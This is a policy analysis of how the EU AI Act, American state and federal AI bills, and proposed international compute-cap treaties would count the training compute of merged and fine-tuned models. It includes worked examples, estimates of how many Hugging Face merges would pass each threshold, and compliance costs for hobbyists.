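If the count passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider can still argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider has to show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. Test results are the obvious evidence, and the Commission also recommends supplying details such as the model's architecture and parameter count. The average of fourteen 8-billion-parameter fine-tunes should be an easy case, since its scores would be close to those of other 8-billion-parameter models. The Commission also considers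 how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and the summed compute of fourteen such parents exceeds it only slightly.

The provider has to supply the evidence. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the class, whether the provider has already made the model refuse dangerous requests or plans other protections. Before rejecting the provider's case, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision and allow it to respond.

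The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class without relying on compute, by designating it as equivalent to the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A merge that turned out to be unexpectedly powerful could therefore be designated even if the hobbyist's compute count was low. The duties would start when the Commission informed the provider, so the provider wouldn't be in breach for the time before.

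### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

The open-source exemptions end at 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit the notice through a secure EU platform for documents.

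The Act's reason for this deadline is that training a large model takes a lot of planning, so the provider can tell in advance whether the model will pass the threshold. That is true of a company that reserves thousands of chips, but a hobbyist can decide on a merge and publish it the same day. If the broad reading were correct, the two-week deadline might pass before the hobbyist had heard of the rule.

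Challenging the classification doesn't suspend the duties. If the European Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, which may be weeks or months before the rejection. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Even the maker of the fourteen-parent merge, if it counted as a provider, would have to follow the rules for frontier models while the Commission reviewed the evidence.

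Some of those rules make little sense for a merge of public models. A provider must protect a systemic-risk model from theft, but anyone with the recipe can download the parents and make the merge again. Other rules require work that would be too much for one person, such as testing a model for systemic risks and tracking serious incidents. Companies that train frontier models already have teams for this work.

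The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a person with no turnover it is €15 million. The Commission has to take the circumstances into account, however, and would be unlikely to fine a hobbyist anything near the maximum.

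## How American laws and treaty proposals count derived models

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't mention merging, but they exempt hobbyists more clearly than the EU's rules do because they place duties only on people or companies that themselves used enough training compute to meet the threshold. Proposed international agreements raise a harder problem because they would ban training above a cap, and one 2025 draft sets the cap so low that the combined training compute of two small models exceeds it.

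### A revoked order and a vetoed bill

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold that many later American texts share. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The order did not specify whether the total for a fine-tuned or merged model includes the compute used to train its parent models. The reporting requirement applied to companies, so a hobbyist would probably have had nothing to report however compute was counted. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

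SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with derived models in far more detail. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a model was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. The compute threshold for fine-tuning is about 7,000 times what it takes to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens.

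Merging would not have counted as fine-tuning under SB 1047, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", and averaging two models' weights uses no data. A merge of covered models fits better under "covered model derivative", a category that included a copy of a covered model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

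Orrick (2024) explains that a developer was anyone who performed the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one above the compute threshold. Making a derivative did not by itself make someone a developer, so a hobbyist who merged two fine-tunes of a covered model would have had no developer's duties, regardless of how much compute was attributed to the merge. These definitions don't address a merge of covered models from two different companies, which would seem to be a derivative of both.

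In the remaining case, merges of models too small to be covered, the definitions contain no instruction to add up the parents' training compute. If a court had added it up anyway, a merge would have needed 139 fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter base model to pass 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, that much training would cost about $70 million, so even this merge might have failed the $100 million cost condition.

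An earlier version of SB 1047 used a relative test, much like the EU's one-third criterion. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original's compute. The later version replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Neither test would have applied to averaging, since both concerned fine-tuning.

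Derivatives mattered more to the companies that trained covered models. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill prohibited making a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. Critics feared that such rules would stop companies from publishing weights, which would have left hobbyists with fewer models to merge. Supporters replied that most open models would never reach the threshold.

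### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on transparency. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's law. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

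California's law (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) and New York's (printed in the amending bill, New York State Senate, 2026) use the same wording to count compute. Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes "the original training run", later training such as reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

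This wording suits a model that a developer trains and then improves. A merge has two or more preceding models and may have several original training runs. The definition doesn't specify whether to count one of these runs or all of them, or how to treat a run that the parents share. It also doesn't list merging as a material modification, though the phrase is broad enough to include it.

This matters little to hobbyists, because the laws also limit who counts as a frontier developer. The person must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and qualifies only if "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. Someone who averages two downloaded models has used perhaps 10^11 FLOP. The merged model might be a frontier model, especially if its parents were, but its maker would not be a frontier developer. The European Commission's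 guidelines seem to lead to a similar result for ordinary models, but only by inference.

A revenue condition further protects hobbyists from the heavier duties. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious safety incidents. Only the clause about the person's own compute protects hobbyists from these lighter duties.

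That clause leaves a gap for companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends another 5 × 10^25 on it. The result is over the threshold, but on a plain reading the company isn't a frontier developer, because its own share is too small. New York leaves less of a gap for companies that cooperate, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that planned a joint model could fall under that phrase, but it would be hard to apply to someone who merges strangers' published files.

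The wording is less helpful when one company trains several branches and merges them. It is natural to add up the branches' compute, since the company used all of it, but the text doesn't state this, while the EU's guidelines do.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The most useful bill for counting derived models is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House with other members in July. Its definition of a frontier model nearly matches the states'. It sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and uses "other substantial modification" in place of "other material modifications".

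The definition of a developer is looser than in the state laws. It covers an entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, but it lacks the states' explicit condition about the computing power the person has used. A hobbyist would have to argue that averaging files doesn't count as having "trained" a model, which is a good argument but one they wouldn't need under the state laws.

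The bill defines "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as releasing weights or adding a feature. These product decisions may take almost no compute, and the definition also leaves unclear whether a merge qualifies. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, which could settle the question.

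Money again separates hobbyists from the heavier duties:

| Tier in the July bill | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The lowest tier has no minimum revenue because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it earns anything. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a revenue threshold even for the basic category of frontier developer, unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois. That threshold would exempt a hobbyist however the compute is counted, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue yet.

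*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three stronger proposals were before Congress by December 2026. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would test models inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably still matter.

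Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), explain how to count a merge. If the act becomes law, the government will need a clear answer, because the act would let it require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is the obvious input to limit.

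Another draft would lower the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks complained that a bill written by Anthropic treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Under a summed-parent count, merging two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would be enough to pass 10^25 FLOP, while passing 10^26 would take sixteen.

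### Treaties that cap training

The idea of an international cap is older than most of these bills. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

A more recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

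The main text expresses the scale of training as "total training FLOP" and applies the limits to training runs. It doesn't define training more fully or mention merged or combined models, and it leaves the legal wording to a draft agreement in an appendix. A limit on each run might not apply to a merge, since averaging isn't a training run in the usual sense. A limit on all the compute behind a model would apply, but someone would have to decide how to add it up.

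For a merge of two 8-billion-parameter fine-tunes, the choice of counting rule would lead to three different results:

| What counts | Compute | Result under the proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| The merging step only | 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP | No approval needed |
| All distinct training, with the shared run counted once | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Both parents' totals added together | 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

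With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, all three methods put this merge far below the line, so double counting raises its compute total but doesn't change its legal status. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is just above the training compute of a model that people run at home, so counting that model's pre-training twice would exceed it. The simplest possible hobby merge would then be illegal, even though each of its parents was under the cap.

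Double counting matters less for larger models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. TNG's first Chimera, which has R1 as a parent, would therefore exceed the cap with or without double counting. Its status would depend on whether merging existing models counts as new training. The proposal is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, but that doesn't settle whether people could keep merging current models into new ones.

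Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change the caps. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they want to restrict AI research partly to stop that trend. If it continued, the parties would have a reason to lower the cap, and more hobby models would fall near or above it. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them.

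### A duty to report and a ban

When a reporting rule overcounts compute, the usual result is unnecessary paperwork. Someone whom New York wrongly treated as a frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with a contact method, a release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things. A careful Hugging Face page already has most of this. Reporting a serious incident within 72 hours would be harder for one person, and Morrison Foerster put the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million. But the person could comply and still publish the merge.

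If a treaty bans compute above a cap, no filing can make a merge over the cap legal. Showing that the merged model is no more capable than its parents doesn't help either, unless the treaty includes an exemption. Legality otherwise depends only on the compute count, so a counting error can wrongly prohibit or permit a merge.

Some bans don't depend on a count in this way. SB 1047's prohibition applied only when there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A model that a hobbyist makes by averaging two small ones is plainly not superintelligent, however much compute its parents used. A licensing rule such as the MONITOR Act's falls between a reporting requirement and a ban, since an applicant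 can get permission but has to wait for it.

A compute ban on merges would also be very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues rely on tracking AI chips, and would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half their advertised speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so tracking chips is a sensible way to detect large training runs. It wouldn't detect a merge, which takes minutes on a computer with no AI chip. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

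Supporters of a ban could still defend a summed-parent rule. If training above the cap might lead to extinction, a loophole is much more dangerous than it would be under a reporting law, and wrongly banning some hobby projects may seem a minor harm. Scher and colleagues argue similarly for a low cap, since nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities.

That reasoning justifies caution about how much training takes place, but not counting the same training twice. A low cap already provides a safety margin. A summed-parent rule widens that margin with every parent, even though Wang and colleagues found in experiments that each added parent brings a smaller gain. The proposal also has a better way to handle a developer who plans to split a large run into branches. Any branch above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods,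 so the coalition could refuse the plan before there was anything to merge.

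## How adding up parents overcounts, and whom it would catch

For one merge of two fine-tunes, a summed-parent rule is simple addition. But a merge can become the parent of another merge, so the rule then has to add totals that are already sums. After a few generations, the result can be many times larger than the compute used in all the training.

### The count as a recursion

Write S(m) for the summed-parent count of a model m. If someone trained m from scratch, S(m) is the compute of that training run. If m is a fine-tune, S(m) is the base model's count plus the compute of the fine-tuning. If m is a merge with parents p₁ to pₙ:

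S(m) = S(p₁) + S(p₂) + … + S(pₙ) + ε

Here ε is the compute used by the merging step, which is small enough to ignore. The definition is recursive, because the total for one model depends on the totals for earlier ones. Calculating it means following every parent back to the runs where training began.

In the merge of the code fine-tune and the Japanese fine-tune, two routes lead from the base model to the merge, one through each parent. The rule counts the base model's pre-training once for each route. In general, if C₁, C₂ and so on are the distinct training runs in a merge's history, and N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of routes from each run to the merge:

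S(m) = N₁C₁ + N₂C₂ + …

Suppose someone merges that merge with the code fine-tune again, in equal parts. The new file is three-quarters code fine-tune and one-quarter Japanese fine-tune. The base model's training compute is now counted three times, so with an 8-billion-parameter base the total is 3 × 7.2 × 10^23, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But anyone could make the same file (apart from rounding) in one step, by merging the two fine-tunes with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and then the total would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

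The rule also counts each parent's compute in full, however little of that parent ends up in the merge. One Hugging Face account has published a series of 4-billion-parameter merges, made by task arithmetic, whose names differ only in λ, the number that scales the fine-tunes' changes. The values include 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.6. At λ = 0, the merge is the same as the base model by the usual formula, but a summed-parent rule would still count all of its parents.

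Counts grow fastest when every parent is itself a merge. If each generation merges two models from the generation before, the count doubles every time, and after k generations from a base model with compute C it is:

S = 2^k × C

The table shows how many generations of such merging it takes to pass three thresholds.

| Base model | Pre-training compute | Generations to pass 10^24 | To pass 10^25 | To pass 10^26 |
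|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

One line of descent from Llama-3-8B's chat version has 34 levels. If every level were a merge of two models from the level above, the hobby model at the end would have a count of 2^34 × 7.2 × 10^23, or about 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP. That is about 27 million times the figure for Grok-3, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3's figure is the highest on Epoch AI's 2025 list of large models.

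In real lineages, the total doesn't double at every level, because some steps are fine-tunes or compressed copies, and hobbyists often combine a favourite merge with an ordinary fine-tune. If one parent is always an ordinary fine-tune, each merge adds C only once, and 34 merges in a row give 35 × 7.2 × 10^23, or 2.5 × 10^25. A model that someone could run on a gaming computer would still be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

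### Six cases

The cases below range from a hobby project done in an evening to a large training effort deliberately split into parts. They exclude the compute used for fine-tuning.

| Case | What goes into the merge | Distinct training (FLOP) | Summed-parent count (FLOP) | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two fine-tunes of one 70-billion-parameter base | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 | 2 times |
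| B | Four generations of pairwise merges from one 8-billion-parameter base | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 16 times |
| C | Three DeepSeek models with one base | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3 times |
| D | Ten checkpoints of one 12-billion-parameter run | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 9.6 times |
| E | Ten models that one developer trained separately | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | None |
| F | Two unrelated public models of about 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | None |

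Case A, a merge of two fine-tunes of the same base model, is the most ordinary. Epoch AI puts Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the usual shortcut's estimate for 15 trillion tokens. A merge of two of its fine-tunes would count as 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model of similar size, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a merge of two of its fine-tunes would count as 1.6 × 10^25. Merging two descendants of any base model above 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, even if no training run in the merge's history was that large.

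In case B, sixteen routes lead from the base to the final merge. They could pass through sixteen different fine-tunes or as few as two. With two, a hobbyist could reach the final merge in seven merges by trying different proportions at each stage. If all seven were weighted averages, the last would be a weighted average of the original two fine-tunes, and a single merge of those two could have produced it with a count of 1.4 × 10^24. Using seven merges gives the same 8-billion-parameter file a count roughly equal to the compute Epoch AI estimates for Mistral Large, the French company Mistral's top model of early 2024.

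#### The three-parent Chimera

Case C is a real model, TNG's R1T2. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) names its parents as R1-0528, R1 and V3-0324, which share one base. Only 37 billion of that base's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts*. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

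Three times that is 9.9 × 10^24, 1.4% short of 10^25. The parents' further training could easily make up the difference, since it would need to average only 1.5% of pre-training. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about 4 × 10^24 for R1 is a fifth higher than the figure for pre-training alone, and three parents at that level would total 1.2 × 10^25.

The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so TNG could honestly report a figure above or below the threshold. Compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, call for standard methods. A summed-parent rule makes the problem worse because, in TNG's case, it counts the same pre-training run three times, along with any error in estimating it. If the three parents were unrelated, an overestimate for one might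 partly cancel an underestimate for another.

R1T2's test results don't resemble those of a model with three times its parents' compute. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, a copy of TNG's description page, gives these scores:

| Test | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T2 (the merge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
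| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 64.4 |

On all four tests, the merge matched or beat two of its parents and scored below the third. TNG recommends it as a cheaper alternative to R1-0528 for people who don't need that model's full ability.

#### Ten checkpoints

For case D, take a laboratory that trains a 12-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. It saves ten checkpoints over the last tenth of the run, when training is 91%, 92% and so on up to 100% complete, and releases their average. If the rule treats the checkpoints as parents, the count is:

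(0.91 + 0.92 + … + 1.00) × 1.08 × 10^24 = 9.55 × 1.08 × 10^24 = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

The laboratory used about a ninth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but its model would exceed that threshold under the rule. If it then merged three fine-tunes of the averaged model, the count would triple to 3.1 × 10^25. It could avoid nearly all of the added count by releasing its last checkpoint instead, perhaps a slightly worse model. This would be a strange result for a rule about merging, since *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes today's methods as having grown out of checkpoint averaging.

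#### Two cases without double counting

Case E is the one a summed-parent rule is meant for. A developer trains ten models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, so that every model stays well below 10^25, and then combines them. The summed-parent count is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly how much compute the developer used and equals Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, renting the chips would cost about $21 million.

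The summed-parent count may still misstate what the developer got for the money, since models trained separately from the start usually can't be averaged. A developer who wanted a useful result would probably train one model first and then branch from it. Suppose each of the ten models has 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training behind it, and the first 2 × 10^24 is a single run that all ten share. The developer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the shared run and 1 × 10^24 on each branch, or 1.2 × 10^25 in total, while the summed-parent count is still 3 × 10^25. Both figures are above 10^25, so a regulator could catch this developer even if it counted the shared run only once.

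Case F also has no double counting, but it is harder to deal with. A hobbyist downloads descendants of Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B and combines them by some method. Adding 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.4 × 10^25, and counting each training run once gives the same total because the models share no training. Yet the hobbyist used almost no compute, and the result would probably be no better than the stronger of the two models.

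Such combinations are rare today. Crisostomi writes that merging fine-tunes of one base is by far the most widely adopted approach in the open-source community. But if methods for matching unrelated models improve, more merges will look like case F. A regulator who only fixed the double counting would still treat that hobbyist like the developer who spent $21 million.

### How many published merges would pass each line

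Nobody seems to have published a count of the merges that a summed-parent rule would put above each threshold, but a rough estimate is possible. The estimate does not show how many makers would have legal duties, which depends on who the law treats as a provider or developer.

The best starting point is Rahman and colleagues' June 2025 table of recorded merges by base model. The nine base models used here account for 11,074 of the 13,028 merges in the dataset. For the Llama models, the table below uses Epoch AI's compute figures for the Llama 3 family and applies them to Llama 3.1 as well. Epoch AI's figure for Qwen2.5-72B implies about 18 trillion training tokens, and the table assumes the same number for the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Mistral has not published a token count for its 7-billion-parameter model, so the table uses a cautious guess of 2 trillion.

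| Base model | Recorded merges | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Routes needed to pass 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 186 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1,254 | 8.4 × 10^22 (guess) | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,132 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | 3,660 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,166 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,049 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 |
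| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,519 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2 |

The last column gives the number of routes from the base model to the merge. A merge of three fine-tunes has three routes, and so does a merge of a fine-tune with an earlier two-parent merge. Every true merge has at least two routes, so all 2,519 recorded merges of Llama-3.1-70B should pass 10^25.

Some of those records are doubtful. They may include compressed copies of merges, and a merge with ancestors in two families could appear under both. There is also no good data on how many routes a typical merge has. The estimate therefore uses three sets of assumptions:

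- Low: half of the 11,074 records are copies, duplicates or mistakes, every merge has two routes, and no merges exist outside the records.
- Middle: Hugging Face has about 21,000 merges, the rough figure for August 2026, spread over base models as they were in 2025. Half have two routes, 30% have four and 20% have sixteen.
- High: there is one unrecorded merge for every recorded one, which makes 42,000, and each has sixteen routes.

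The middle and high estimates also assume that merges outside the nine families, about 15% of the total, exceed 10^23 but none of the higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Low | Middle | High | Thousands of merges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 5,500 | 21,000 | 42,000 | Yes |
| 10^24 | 4,800 | 16,000 | 36,000 | Yes |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 7,000 | 31,000 | Probably |
| 10^26 | 0 | 800 | 8,000 | Probably not |

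The mix of routes in the middle estimate is a guess, and it greatly affects the counts at 10^25 and 10^26. If all 21,000 merges had only two routes, about 4,000 would pass 10^25 and none would pass 10^26. The figures for 10^26 are especially fragile because they depend on sixteen-route merges of the 70-billion-parameter model, which barely pass at 1.008 × 10^26.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) classified 827 of 2,934 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard as merges, which gives a firm minimum for the number of merges but not for their compute. Among descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, 81 of 143 (57%) were merges, compared with the 17% implied by Rahman and colleagues' counts for that family. People seem to submit merges for testing more often than they submit other derivatives.

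The distribution of training compute across base models has probably shifted upwards since mid-2025, because developers now train small models on more data. The European Commission's examples include a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens would use 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so merging six fine-tunes of it, rather than fourteen, would be enough to pass 10^25 FLOP.

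#### How much of this comes from adding up

Summing the parents' compute makes little difference at a threshold of 10^23. Every base model except the smallest Qwen model and possibly Mistral's exceeds that threshold before merging, so a rule that counted each training run once would catch nearly the same merges. At 10^24, about half of the merges caught are caught only because of the summing. Base models with 14 billion parameters or more already exceed that threshold, but the 4,792 merges of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models cross it only because the rule counts their pre-training at least twice.

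At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, every merge in the estimate that crosses the line does so only because of double counting. None of the nine base models took that much compute to train, and fine-tuning adds too little to make up the difference. Some other merges would cross it without double counting, such as any merge of Llama 3.1 405B, whose base took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but few hobbyists can run a model that large.

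The 7,000 merges would far outnumber the other models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had identified 33 models at that level by 2025, deliberately excluding fine-tunes and other variants. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That report warned that regulators would have trouble with a fixed threshold once the number of models reached the hundreds. It counted DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, whereas a summed-parent rule would count that run twice for a merge of the two.

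#### Who the makers are

Most of the merges above 10^25 would come from people who work with 70-billion-parameter models at home. Some of their models are made only as ingredients for further merges. *MergeFuel*, a hobbyist's collection on Hugging Face, consists of such models, several with 118 billion parameters. Under a summed-parent rule, each would need its own compute count, which would then be added to the count of every merge made from it.

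Summing parents' compute would also catch researchers. Hitit and colleagues made about 2,100 merges for their study of random fine-tunes. One of their base models, Qwen3 8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so any merge of six or more of its fine-tunes would pass 10^25 FLOP. They made more than 300 such merges. The AI Act excludes models used for research before they go on the market, but a treaty that capped compute would need a similar exception.

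Most of these files have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's full download history. More than half of the site's 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they accounted for only 2.4% of downloads. In a closer study of 2,875 popular models, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. The λ series described earlier had about 45 downloads per file.

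Downloads can understate use, however. *Assembly of Experts* reports that the first Chimera was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day in May 2025 through a single hosting service. A later copy of the model's page, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, shows 66 downloads in a month. People use a merge of that size through companies with servers, so one download can serve thousands of them. There is a reasonable case for some oversight of widely used merges, but a summed-parent count doesn't identify them.

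### What it would cost one maker

No published estimate covers a hobbyist's costs, so the figures here are rough guesses based on EU-style duties and €50 an hour for the maker's time. They assume the law treats the maker as a provider, which it probably doesn't for most hobbyists.

Below 10^25 FLOP, a maker who qualified for the open-source exemptions would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Writing both for the first time might take two days, or €800, and adapting them for each later merge might take an hour. That is tolerable for one merge, but some people make a very large number. One user's collection of experimental merges, listed on Hugging Face's *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*, has 1,292 items. If the user had made all of them, the paperwork would take about 33 weeks full-time, worth €65,000.

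Even the two-day figure applies only if the information exists. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, 43% of downloads in their closer study were of models whose developers had not disclosed their training data, which leaves the maker of a merge with nothing to summarise. The licence on a parent's page may also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that in 15% of them the derivative had a different licence, usually a more permissive one, in some cases apparently against the original terms. Someone who trusted such a licence label could believe that a merge qualified as open source when it didn't.

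Working out the compute total could be harder than writing the documents. When a developer hasn't published a model's size and training data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the Commission's 30% margin. For Llama 3 70B, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24. A hobbyist with only that estimate would conclude that the base model was over the EU's threshold before any merging.

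Above 10^25, the systemic-risk duties apply and the cost rises sharply. For each merge, the required work might take a skilled person a month if done very thinly or six months if done properly, at a cost of about €8,000 to €50,000. Renting chips to run the tests would add perhaps a few hundred euros for a 70-billion-parameter model. A hobbyist who published six versions of a 70-billion-parameter merge, differing only in the value of λ, would face at least €48,000 in costs if each counted as a separate model.

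Few people would pay that for a hobby. Makers might instead post a notice like the one on TNG's Hugging Face page for R1T2, which recommends that users in the EU either assess their own compliance with the AI Act or stop using the Chimera models there after 1 August 2025. An easier option for a hobbyist is to leave the parents' names off the page, since Hugging Face doesn't require them and the count can't be worked out without them.

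## Other ways to count a merge's compute

The plain sum overcounts because it counts each training run's compute once for every route from that run to the merge. A regulator who wanted to keep a compute threshold could use one of five serious alternatives. They require different amounts of information, and some would miss the large pooled efforts that the plain sum is meant to catch.

### Five rules on six cases

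The count-once rule sets every number of routes to 1. If C₁ to Cₖ are the distinct training runs behind a merge m, its count is:

U(m) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ

Under a largest-parent rule, the merge takes the highest count among its parents p₁ to pₙ:

M(m) = max[M(p₁), M(p₂), …, M(pₙ)]

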